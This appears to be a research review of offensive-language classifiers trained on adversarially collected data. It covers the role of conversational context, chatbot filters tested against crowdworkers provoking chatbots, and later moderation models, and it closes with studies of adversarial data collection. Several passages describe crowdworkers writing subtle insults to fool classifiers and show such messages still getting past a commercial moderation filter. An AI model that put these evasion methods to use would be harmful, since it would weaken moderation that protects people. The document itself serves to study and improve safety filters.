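The table gives the average offensive-class F1 over five training runs, with the standard deviation. The last two columns are estimates based on this score and the weighted F1, which the paper also reports. Because 90% of the test messages are safe, the two scores together determine the number of errors of each kind. For example, BERT with segments and no context has a weighted F1 of 91.2, so its safe-class F1 is (91.2 − 0.1 × 59.0) / 0.9, or 94.8. The only counts that would produce both scores are about 200 correct flags and 180 false alarms.

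| Model | Context | F1 | Offensive replies caught, of 300 | Safe replies flagged, of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | No | 37.1 ± 2.6 | 90 | 90 |
| fastText | Yes | 23.6 ± 1.9 | 60 | 150 |
| BERT | No | 56.8 ± 1.6 | 200 | 200 |
| BERT | Yes | 60.5 ± 1.3 | 180 | 110 |
| BERT with segments | No | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 200 | 180 |
| BERT with segments | Yes | 66.4 ± 2.2 | 200 | 110 |

Context raised F1 by 3.7 points for plain BERT (95% interval about 2 to 6) and by 7.4 points for BERT with segments (about 4 to 11). The intervals are estimates based on the spread between runs. Without context, the segments have nothing to separate, so the two BERT designs should score about the same, and the 2.2-point difference between them is probably noise.

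On these estimates, context mainly helped BERT stop flagging harmless replies. False alarms fell by about 40% with segments, while the number of offensive replies caught hardly changed. With a lower threshold, BERT could presumably have caught more insults instead of raising fewer false alarms.

### Why context hurt fastText

Dinan and colleagues suggest that fastText's representation is too simple to take context into account. The word counts in the menu example support this. The conversation before the remark has 37 words and the remark has five, so if fastText averages all 42, the remark contributes only 12% of the result. The rest comes from small talk of a kind that precedes both safe and offensive replies.

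fastText also can't learn to ignore the context. Its linear layer gives each word a fixed score, and the classification depends on the average of those scores. A word has the same score wherever it appears, so setting the scores of the context words to zero would also erase those words from the reply.

The model also can't connect the two messages. "Reading the menu doesnt count" adds the same amount to the total after "i love to read" as after "i love to swim", although it is a joke at someone's expense only in the first conversation.

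### How much can a classifier tell from the reply alone?

A3 had classified all 3,000 offensive replies as safe. After training on replies of this kind, BERT caught about 200 of the 300 in the test without seeing any of the conversation before them. It also flagged about 7% of the safe replies, so it would have caught only about 20 of the offensive ones if their wording had contained no clues. Perhaps two thirds of the offensive replies therefore differed from safe ones in their own wording, and A3 had missed them mostly because it had not trained on similar replies.

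These two thirds may not all have been offensive on their own, because the classifier may have been partly sorting messages by source, as with the single-turn data. It could learn that a dismissive phrase like "doesnt count" seldom appears in friendly small talk, and flag the menu remark for that phrase rather than for what made it offensive. The paper doesn't report showing people each reply alone and asking whether it was acceptable, which would be needed to count the replies that depend on context.

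The gain from context has a similar problem. Each safe reply is what the other person actually said next, while each offensive reply comes from a worker who joined partway through. A classifier might detect that the offensive reply doesn't quite belong, which is close to what BERT's developers first trained it to do. Moving the offensive replies into other conversations would help test this. A classifier that detects offensive meaning in context should stop flagging the menu remark when it follows a conversation about swimming.

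### Does context usually matter?

Dinan and colleagues conclude that using context is "critical to making these systems robust". The following year, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found little sign in *Toxicity Detection* that context helps classifiers.

In a first experiment, two separate groups of crowdworkers judged 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussions. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment (the parent). The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

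Context changed about 5% of the labels overall, but more than half of the toxic ones. Nearly all the comments were harmless with or without context. Only 16 were toxic to the group that saw the context, and nine of those looked acceptable to the group that didn't. These numbers are tiny, and two groups of people would disagree on some borderline comments even if they saw the same thing.

For the classifiers, the researchers collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them with context. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one (50% is chance). BERT scored 73.5% without the parent comment and the same with it, using a design much like the 2019 one with segments to include the parent. Perspective's score rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when the researchers joined the parent to the comment, but the difference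 wasn't statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that context doesn't help, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic. The researchers used 60% of the comments for training and 20% for testing, so BERT learned from about 90 toxic examples and each test had about 30. The 2019 classifiers trained on 2,400 offensive replies. Pavlopoulos and colleagues blame the rarity of context-sensitive comments and call for larger datasets.

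Some of the same researchers then built a dataset for *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They took 10,000 comments from news sites that people had already rated without context, and had new raters judge them with the parent comment in view. One example is "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile on its own but was a reply to a comment asking for the title of a film. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments, so again about 5% changed.

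They defined a comment's context sensitivity as

δ = share of raters calling it toxic without the parent − share calling it toxic with the parent

They then ran Perspective on the comments with and without the parent comment. Including the parent made no visible difference to Perspective's error over the whole dataset, but it clearly reduced the error on comments where δ was at least 0.2 in either direction.

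These comments may be rare, but a version of BERT given only the comment could predict fairly well whether seeing the parent comment would change people's judgment of it (an AUC of 80.5%). A platform could use such a model to decide when a moderator needs to see the conversation.

Context made a much larger difference in a study of Twitter. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had the same pool of crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart, once with the earlier tweets in the conversation and once without. Workers labeled 18% of the tweets abusive without the conversation and 10% with it. Much of the change involved swearing, which often turned out to be friends joking. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label fell from 0.77 without the conversation to 0.39 with it.

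| Messages | Toxic or abusive without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| 8,018 tweets (Menini and colleagues) | 18% | 10% |

Context affected ratings of the news comments in the same direction as ratings of the tweets, lowering the share of raters who called a comment toxic about two and a half times as often as it raised it. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the 2020 study, but context had the opposite effect on the Wikipedia comments. The toxic share also rose in that study's larger collection, from 0.6% of the 10,000 comments labelled without context to 1.5% of the 10,000 labelled with it.

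The Twitter sample may exaggerate how often context clears a message. Menini and colleagues could retrieve only 38% of the abusive tweets in an existing dataset, against 55% of the others, because users or Twitter had removed the rest. The abusive-looking tweets that remained were probably more often jokes that nobody had minded.

BERT did worse at predicting the labels that people gave in context. Its macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.893 on the tweets alone and at best 0.766 with context. The gap remained when the researchers made the two datasets equal in size and balance. Judgments made in context are therefore harder to predict, perhaps because swearing is no longer a reliable clue to the label. The gap doesn't show that context harms a classifier, since each version had to match a different set of labels. Measuring the value of context would have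 required testing a classifier that saw only the tweet against the labels people gave in context.

The disagreement about whether context matters comes largely from how researchers choose their messages. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a random sample depend on context, and that a classifier gets half of those right only if it reads the context. Reading it then raises accuracy by only 2.5 points, which a small test could easily miss. The multi-turn workers were looking for replies that a classifier would pass without context, so they had an incentive to produce cases that are rare in a random sample. If Dinan and colleagues mean that context is critical against people who know that a filter reads one message at a time, the later studies don't contradict them. But that claim doesn't imply that most offensive messages on a forum depend on context.

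Another limitation of the 2019 data is that workers used context only to make innocent-looking replies offensive, never to make rude-looking ones acceptable. The second effect was more common on Twitter, and a classifier can't learn it from friendly small talk and insults.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that toxicity belongs to a message, its context and its audience together, so text alone has no toxicity to measure. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask how often context matters. The 2019 instructions partly fit this view, since workers were asked what is "ok" to say to someone you just met online. Workers in the single-turn rounds therefore had a context in mind too, but it was the same for every message.

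### DiaSafety

DiaSafety, a stricter dataset, includes only replies that people consider harmless on their own. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, call a reply context-sensitive if it is safe by itself but unsafe because of what came before. For example, a chatbot might answer "You are totally a troll" with "Aren't you?" The dataset contains about 11,500 message-reply pairs, of which 5,181 are unsafe. Most come from Reddit, and the rest from existing datasets and chatbots.

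To enforce the definition, the researchers first removed replies that the toxicity detector Detoxify scored above 0.3. They then showed annotators each remaining reply alone and discarded it if the annotators found it unsafe. Finally, they had the replies that were left labelled in context. A program did most of this labelling for two of the five categories, and its labels matched people's in 92% and 93% of the cases checked. Annotators agreed only modestly on the other three categories, with chance-corrected scores between 0.24 and 0.50.

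The researchers trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to recognise safe replies and the five unsafe categories, with and without the earlier message.

| Category | F1 without context | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 81.2 | 86.8 |
| Offends the user | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Gives medical advice without being qualified | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Agrees with something toxic | 80.9 | 94.5 |
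| Expresses a biased opinion | 48.6 | 66.0 |
| Average | 70.6 | 84.0 |

Context added 13.4 points on average and 22 points for replies that offend the user, the category closest to the 2019 task. Both gains are larger than the 7.4 points in 2019, as expected when every unsafe reply depends on context, but the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

RoBERTa reached 70.6 without the earlier message, even though people had confirmed that these replies were harmless on their own. It must have relied on indirect clues, such as medical vocabulary for medical advice and phrases like "I agree" for agreement, which the labelling program had itself looked for. So the 59.0 that BERT reached without context in 2019 doesn't prove that the replies it classified were offensive in themselves.

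Sun and colleagues also tested the 2019 multi-turn classifier on the simpler task of separating safe from unsafe replies. Its macro F1 was 59.3, compared with 50.8 for random guessing. It flagged 56% of the unsafe replies and 37% of the safe ones. A later classifier from the same laboratory reached a macro F1 of 66.5, and RoBERTa reached 85.7 after training on DiaSafety.

The test puts the 2019 classifier at a disadvantage because it was never trained to flag medical advice or replies that ignore someone's distress. Nearly a fifth of the unsafe replies are medical advice, and most of those would be "ok" in a friendly conversation. Scoring the classifier on just the replies that offend the user would be fairer, but Sun and colleagues report only the overall score.

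The researchers suggest that the older classifiers had learned to ignore context, because many of the unsafe replies in their training data were recognisable without it. Another possibility is that the 2019 classifier read the context but didn't work out how the reply related to it. Detoxify, which judges a single piece of text, flagged 5% of the unsafe cases when given only the reply. When the researchers joined the earlier message to the reply, Detoxify's macro F1 rose to 59.3, the same as the 2019 classifier's, with almost the same balance of errors. Detoxify was presumably reacting to unpleasant words in the earlier message, and the 2019 classifier may have done the same. Running the 2019 classifier on the replies alone would help to show which explanation is right.

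### Do newer models use context well?

Recent studies suggest that context can help considerably when it supplies a missing fact. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), a short description of the video or post under discussion raised recall by an average of 12 percentage points across four language models. None of the models flagged the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the added context showed that it referred to a politician who had struggled through an interview. Recall can also rise because a model flags more comments of every kind, so the increase doesn't measure how much the models' judgment improved.

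Other kinds of context help less. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* reviews earlier work and finds that generic context often makes little difference or hurts performance, while article titles and previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points in several studies.

Models can also react to the general tone of the context. This happens in guard models, which screen users' requests to a language model and its responses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that a harmful request made a guard model more likely to flag the response, even a safe one. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding harmless Wikipedia documents to the input made guard models more likely to judge content safe, which reduced false alarms but also caused them to miss unsafe content. Missing unsafe content is the more worrying error for the kind of attack in the 2019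 study, where workers put their insults into friendly conversations.

Seeing the context makes people judge some messages more toxic and others less, so a rule such as "flag more after a hostile message" won't reproduce their judgments. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had a language model write surrounding comments for posts about eight social groups. These comments tended to change annotators' judgments from acceptable to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to acceptable for posts about the other groups. Existing moderation systems agreed with members of the group concerned 63.6% of the time overall, and 59.6% of the time on posts with context. Invented conversations may be easier or harder to interpret than real ones. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) used real Reddit threads in six languages and asked models to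 explain what a comment implies. The models did better than chance but left "a lot of room for improvement", and many of the disagreements between annotators reflected reasonable alternative readings.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that showing a model the conversation isn't enough. Yue and Vance compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments and found that the models treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

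Replies contain "you" more often the deeper they are in a thread, so Haiku wrongly reported that discussions become more toxic as they go on. Showing it the parent comment should have made clear that "you" was just part of an answer. Instead, the false trend among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. Human raters went the other way. On the news comments that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled, those who saw the parent called 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for those who didn't. (This drop is slightly larger than the 5.3% of labels that changed in the original study, presumably because the two studies drew the line between toxic and non-toxic differently.)

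A classifier could learn the same habit from the 2019 data, where safe speakers mostly talk about themselves and offensive ones often talk about the reader. Yue and Vance also found this pattern on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in conversations between people and chatbots.

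## How did the classifiers and the data fare in later tests?

Dinan and colleagues wanted their classifiers to protect chatbots, but tested them only on messages that people had written. A year later, Xu and colleagues tried the multi-turn classifier on conversations in which people were provoking real chatbots. It filtered out about half of the unacceptable replies, and newer classifiers did much better.

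### Conversations with provoked chatbots

Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with several chatbots and try to get them to say something unsafe. Unlike in 2019, a worker could succeed with an innocent question if the chatbot gave a bad answer. The researchers later revised the instructions to recommend open questions about sensitive subjects, because existing classifiers easily caught profanity. In one exchange, a worker says that old people are gross, and the chatbot agrees.

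The workers produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. The test portion has 2,598 messages, 944 of them offensive.

| Classifier | Trained on chatbot conversations? | F1, chatbot conversations | F1, 2019 adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 multi-turn classifier | No | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Newer transformer, 256 million parameters | No | 61.0 | 80.4 |
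| Newer transformer, 622 million | No | 60.7 | 85.9 |
| Same size, sees one message at a time | Yes | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Same size, sees the conversation | Yes | 80.8 | 83.9 |

The 2019 classifier's F1 of 48.3 is poor. Flagging all 2,598 messages would have scored 53.3, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 100%. The 48.3 isn't directly comparable with the 66.4 that the same kind of classifier reached on the 2019 conversations, because only 10% of those replies were offensive and flagging everything would have scored 18. Depending on its precision, the 2019 classifier could have caught between 32% and 72% of the offensive messages in the chatbot conversations.

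Most of the rise in F1 to 80.8 came from better-matched training data. Adding the chatbot conversations to the 622-million-parameter transformer's training data raised its F1 by 20 points. Model size made no difference on this test, and context added only 2.5 points.

The step from 48.3 to 61.0 is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues credit pretraining, since their transformers were first trained on a huge collection of Reddit discussions, which resemble dialogue more than BERT's training text does. The single-message results support this explanation. On the 2019 adversarial test, A3 scored 67.6, and the smaller of the new transformers scored 80.4 after training on the same named datasets.

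However, the 2019 multi-turn classifier scored only 51.4 on that test, 16 points below A3, although both were BERT models. Training for conversations evidently made it worse at judging single messages, perhaps because of the mix of data. The same weakness could account for some of the 12.7 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to pretraining. Testing A3 on the chatbot conversations would have helped to settle this, but they could not run it on them.

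The 20-point gain from matched data also calls for some caution, because the training and test conversations came from the same collection. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports that people always took the odd-numbered turns, that messages on those turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and that a classifier had learned this pattern. But a classifier given only one message at a time can't count turns, and it still reached 78.3.

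Every classifier in the comparison was trained on 2019 data, so the results don't show how much that data helped. To measure this, Xu and colleagues would have had to train one of the newer transformers without it.

### The 2019 classifier as a chatbot filter

Xu and colleagues also attached the classifiers to a version of BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. If a classifier flagged the user's message or the chatbot's planned reply, the system asked, "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggested a random topic. Three people judged each system's reply in 180 adversarial conversations that the researchers had kept out of training.

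The last column of the table gives the share of replies that each system replaced in normal conversation, because a filter that always changed the subject would do very well on this test but be useless.

| Filter | Acceptable replies under attack | Replies that most people would find unsafe | Replies replaced in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 12.2% | – |
| 2019 multi-turn classifier | 78.2% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
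| Newer classifier | 87.2% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Newer classifier, also trained on chatbot conversations | 94.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The 2019 classifier reduced unacceptable replies from 45% to 22%, even though its training data contained nothing written by a chatbot. The filter's design may have helped, because the classifier could also stop an exchange by detecting the user's provocation, and human provocations were closer to its training data than chatbot replies were.

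It did less well on the worst replies. The number of replies that most people would find unsafe fell by only about a third, from roughly 22 to 15, while the number that fewer than one person in ten would object to fell by nearly two thirds. The counts are small, but a safety filter should reduce the worst replies the most. It did not, possibly because the 2019 workers had written many mild remarks that were too rude or too personal to say to a stranger.

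The newer filters let through fewer bad replies even though they interrupted less often. With Xu and colleagues' transformer, trained without chatbot conversations, the share of acceptable replies was 9 points higher than with the 2019 classifier. Training on those conversations added another 7 points. With 180 conversations in the test, each gain has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so it isn't clear which change helped more.

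If the 2019 filter had an independent 4.9% chance of replacing each reply, a person who received seven replies would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one pointless change of subject. With the best filter, the chance would be about 2%. Even so, when people were asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, they showed no significant preference between BlenderBot with the 2019 filter and without it.

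### Did the 2019 messages stay difficult?

By 2023, researchers had classifiers that did far better on the 2019 tests, although performance varied greatly with training. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Mozes and colleagues trained short prompts for two language models, Google's PaLM 62B and the 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed, 66-million-parameter version of BERT. They also tested Xu and colleagues' classifier and OpenAI's Moderation API, a text-screening service for developers.

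| System | 2019 data used in training | F1, adversarial messages | F1, multi-turn replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | Full training sets | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| DistilBERT (Kim and colleagues) | Full training sets | 79.7 | 58.2 |
| Best classifier by Xu and colleagues | Single-turn sets only | 83.9 | 49.7 |
| T5 XXL | 2,000 examples from each set | 91 | 48 |
| PaLM 62B | 80 examples from each set | 77 | 71 |
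| PaLM 62B | 2,000 examples from each set | 91 | 81 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Unknown | 24.3 | 8.2 |

PaLM pulled ahead only after training on this particular data, so its score of 91 doesn't show that size alone was enough to detect insults too subtle for BERT. With only a few examples in its prompt, it matched A3 on the adversarial messages and scored 56 on the multi-turn replies, ten points below the 2019 result. The 2,000 training examples included 1,000 offensive messages, which is not so few compared with the 2,400 in the 2019 training set.

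DistilBERT's result is more surprising, because it is 40% smaller than the BERT model that the workers had been fooling, yet it beat A3 by 12 points on the adversarial messages. Kim and colleagues trained it on more data, including the chatbot conversations, and with different settings. Whatever the reason, catching most of these messages didn't require a much more capable language model than BERT.

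A3 may also have been at a disadvantage, because A2 had misclassified every message in the last single-turn round and A3 probably shared some of its blind spots.

The multi-turn replies remained a harder test for later models. DistilBERT did worse on them than BERT had in 2019, and T5 XXL scored only 48 despite having 11 billion parameters and matching PaLM on single messages. T5 may have needed more examples. After 80 examples, it scored about 18 on the adversarial messages, the same as if it had flagged every message.

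The classifier by Xu and colleagues scored 80.8 on its own chatbot conversations but 49.7 on the 2019 conversations, while the 2019 multi-turn classifier scored 66.4 on its own conversations and 48.3 on the chatbot ones. Although the two lower scores are close, 49.7 is a much better result than 48.3 because offensive messages are much rarer in the 2019 test. According to the training command on Xu and colleagues' project page, their classifier was not trained on the 2019 multi-turn replies.

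OpenAI's Moderation API did badly. If nearly everything it flagged was offensive, its F1 scores imply that it caught about 14% of the offensive adversarial messages and 4% of the offensive multi-turn replies. It did much better on the standard messages, with an F1 of 67.2. So in 2023, messages written to get past BERT could still get past a commercial filter they weren't written for.

This failure is partly due to a different definition of the task. The API flags violations in categories such as hate, harassment and sexual content, so it could reasonably pass a remark like "reading the menu doesnt count". Kim and colleagues also suspect that the API classifies messages one at a time, which would make the replies harder to classify correctly.

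### Does an adversarial test age faster?

A test becomes less useful when new models score so well that it no longer separates good ones from better ones. This could happen quickly to the adversarial test, since its messages target the weaknesses of a few particular classifiers. The scores below are the best from 2019 on each test, those of the larger transformer that Xu and colleagues trained without chatbot conversations, and those of PaLM with 2,000 examples.

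| Test | Best in 2019 | 622-million-parameter transformer, 2020 | PaLM 62B, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 84.8 | – |
| Standard messages | 88.0 | 95.1 | 95 |
| Adversarial messages | 67.6 | 85.9 | 91 |

Between 2019 and 2023, the best score rose by 23 points on the adversarial test and by 7 on the standard test, which had only 12 points left to gain. By 2020, the newer transformer had closed similar shares of the distance to a perfect score on both tests, 59% on the standard messages and 56% on the adversarial ones. PaLM then closed a little more of the gap on the adversarial messages. The Wikipedia score hardly changed.

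These figures don't support a general rule that adversarial tests become easy for later models sooner than other tests do. The two tests that became easier use the same safe messages, so a model that learns to recognise ConvAI2 text will improve on both. The Wikipedia test doesn't offer this shortcut, and it may also have more borderline labels, which would limit how far any model could improve.

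An adversarial test no longer measures the same thing when researchers apply it to a later classifier. In 2019, A2's pass rate showed how often people could fool A2. PaLM's score of 91 shows that it can recognise messages written to fool A0, A1 and A2, but gives almost no information about how often people could fool PaLM if they tried. The standard test wasn't written to fool a particular classifier, so a score on it means much the same in 2023 as in 2019, apart from changes in how people insult each other.

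A public test can also leak into the training data of later models. This probably didn't inflate PaLM's results much, because if PaLM had memorised the answers, it should have scored better than 67 with a few examples in its prompt.

### What did people use the data for?

Researchers commonly used the 2019 data to train later safety filters. The training command by Xu and colleagues draws half of its examples from Wikipedia comments and a sixth each from the standard messages, adversarial messages and chatbot conversations. Kim and colleagues used all three 2019 datasets to train a filter for large language models.

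In 2025, an international competition on evaluating dialogue systems included the multi-turn replies in its development data. The organisers used a language model to translate them into seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Portuguese (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). Entrants had to build a classifier that separated safe from unsafe chatbot responses.

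The replies were an odd choice for this because the competition counted a response as unsafe if it fell under hazards such as violent crime, weapons, self-harm or hate, and most of the 2019 insults presumably don't. Translation could also turn a backhanded compliment into a sincere one. People who checked the competition's translated test data found that the same translation model had made errors that affected whether a response was safe. The organisers had a stronger model redo the test translations, but they don't report doing the same for the development data.

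The best entry had an AUC of 0.965 on the multilingual test, against 0.810 for the baseline, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B. On a separate test of cultural norms, every system scored close to chance. The 2019 replies made up only about 11% of the available training examples, and the winning team didn't describe its method, so it's impossible to tell whether the replies helped.

Researchers also used a classifier from the 2019 work to judge chatbots automatically. Xu and colleagues gave each chatbot 2,000 conversation openings from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2 and counted how many of its replies the classifier flagged. This is much cheaper than paying people to read the replies, but low rates are hard to interpret because most of the flagged replies could be false alarms. The classifier flagged 3.9% of the replies that people had written in ConvAI2, although their instructions forbade toxic language.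 It flagged 1.8% of BlenderBot's replies to the same conversations, and about 0.6% after some kinds of safety training.

The judge also gave better scores to chatbots that avoided conversation. It flagged only 0.1% of one chatbot's replies to Reddit openings, but that chatbot changed the subject 97% of the time. People found only 68.3% of the same chatbot's replies acceptable in the adversarial conversations.

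Xu and colleagues saw another problem with using a classifier to judge a chatbot that already has a filter. The chatbot will look perfect if the filter and the judge are the same classifier, and if they are different, the result depends largely on how similar they are. The researchers therefore relied on human judges for filtered chatbots.

ParlAI's *Safety Bench*, a set of tests that accompanied a 2021 paper, let any developer whose chatbot takes and returns text use this kind of automatic judging. One test sends the chatbot 180 offensive messages from the 2019 standard collection. It then checks the replies with a list of bad words, a classifier trained on both single-turn collections and, optionally, Perspective. On 500 messages from the chatbot conversations, 70% of the messages that classifier flagged were offensive, and it caught 49% of the offensive messages. For Perspective, the figures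 were 82% and 35%.

The 2019 definition of "ok" affected the results. For example, the classifier flagged a chatbot for saying that it preferred whiskey to wine. This might be awkward to say to a stranger who could be under age, but a developer would probably be puzzled to see it counted as offensive language.

### Newer moderation models

Published scores on the 2019 tests seem to stop in 2023. Developers of later moderation models mostly report results on other data. Meta tested the original Llama Guard on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and on ToxicChat, a public dataset. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* uses the same two datasets and an internal test for its open moderation models. *CHILLGuard* (2026), on a model for screening Chinese text, lists eight test sets, none from 2019. Later scores on the 2019 tests could exist in less visible places. DSTC12,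 the 2025 competition, posted Llama-Guard-3-1B's results for another of its development datasets (an AUC of 0.73 in English) and may have done the same for the 2019 replies.

The move to other tests makes sense, since developers now worry more about requests for help with crimes than about rude small talk. But it leaves unclear whether current filters would catch the kind of insult the 2019 workers wrote. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they would. The moderation models it compared had an average macro F1 of 0.92 on hate-speech examples generated by a language model, but the best reached only 0.73 on offensive tweets.

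The strongest language models of 2026 are far more capable than PaLM 62B and would probably beat its scores if trained on the 2019 data. They couldn't improve much on the adversarial messages, though, because some of the labels are doubtful. If one in ten of the messages labelled offensive were really harmless, a classifier that judged every message correctly would have a recall of 90% and an F1 of about 95. If one in five were harmless, its F1 would be about 89, which is lower than PaLM's score. A model could beat that classifier only by learning the workers' labelling mistakes or by detecting which messages came from ConvAI2.

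## Does writing against a model beat collecting more ordinary examples?

In 2019, A3 clearly beat S3, which was trained on the same amount of standard data, only at catching adversarial messages. Dinan and colleagues also tested both classifiers mostly on messages from the same collections as their training data.

A fairer comparison would assign workers to the two tasks at random, train on equal amounts of data, and test on examples from neither collection. No one seems to have published such a study for offensive language. Two studies came close for other tasks, answering questions about a passage and deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, but they can only suggest what to expect for offensive language.

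### A randomised study of question answering

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Every worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. Everyone got the same base pay, but workers facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, enough to double their pay if all five did. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages.

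The researchers then built three training sets of 11,330 questions each. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. The second set got three of the same five at random, and the third got three questions about that passage from the workers who had no model.

They fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, ten times each on each set. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected answer, averaged separately over three adversarial tests from *Beat the AI* and 12 datasets from other researchers. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

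| Model and tests | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same group | Trained on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversarial tests | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial tests | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| ELECTRA, adversarial tests | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT, other datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, other datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
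| ELECTRA, other datasets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on standard questions gave all three models their best average on the other datasets. Training on the questions that had fooled BERT gave the lowest averages, by 6 to 10 points. Those questions helped RoBERTa a lot on the adversarial tests, but not the other two models. The main exception among the 12 datasets was DROP, another adversarially collected dataset, which requires arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on it after training on the questions that had fooled BERT, and 24.4 after training on standard ones.

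The random sample beat the successful attacks in every row. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. But trying didn't make the questions much harder. Before this training, BERT answered 29.6% of the random sample exactly right, compared with 32.5% of the standard questions about the same passages. Most of the difference between the successful attacks and ordinary questions therefore came from discarding the questions BERT could answer.

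Dinan and colleagues also kept only the successful attacks, leaving out about 70% of what workers wrote. On this evidence, they might have built a better training set by keeping some of the failures. The language-inference study by Nie and colleagues suggests the opposite. At equal sizes, examples that had fooled the model and passed a check by other people were much more valuable for training than unchecked ones, which in later rounds left the model no better than chance. Both results could be right if checking the labels matters more than whether the model was fooled.

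The 2019 classifiers also trained on Wikipedia comments, so a closer parallel is Kaushik and colleagues' experiment adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 datasets when trained on the existing questions alone, 42.2 with the successful attacks added, and 47.7 with the standard questions added. BERT's average rose from 20.2 to 29.3 with the attacks and to 35.4 with the standard questions. The published ELECTRA scores for this comparison repeat many of BERT's, apparently by mistake.

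### Twenty rounds instead of three

In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, workers attacked models that never changed. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the benefit of adversarial data would appear only after many rounds of attack and retraining. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, so that a model could improve quickly.

In each round, the researchers collected 550 statements about the passages from each of three groups of workers. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third wrote against a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Other workers then checked the labels, which left 7,684 statements from the group with no model, 7,102 from the group with the fixed model and 6,911 from the group with the retrained one. For the test, eight language researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without a model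 to fool, and the team dropped 21 whose labels crowdworkers didn't confirm.

Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy only for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, a model trained on data written against the updated model got 84.4% of the test right, even though that data had 10% fewer examples. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model got about 79% right. Data written against the unchanged model gave a result in between, and people scored 93.2%.

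Statements written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for ordinary ones. Their grammar became more complex over the rounds, while the grammar in the other two collections stayed about the same. This fits the fooling rates, which fell only for the updated model, since its workers had to keep finding new ways to fool it.

Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each because workers took longer to write and check them, so 20 ordinary rounds should be compared with about ten adversarial ones. Wallace and colleagues judge that a few adversarial examples were still better value than many ordinary ones, which is plausible because more ordinary data was no longer helping much by then.

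Dinan and colleagues may have stopped one or two rounds too early, which would explain why A3 beat S3 on attacks but not on ordinary messages. Another possibility is that adversarial data overtakes ordinary data only once it covers a subject densely, however many rounds that takes. By the end of round 4, each group in the later study had written 2,200 statements, or 220 per passage. The 2019 workers wrote 3,000 successful messages on anything they liked, with prompts drawn from more than a thousand topics. If dense coverage is what matters, three rounds were far too few, and 20 rounds of that size would have been too few as well. The later study can't separate the two explanations, because the number of examples grew with every round.

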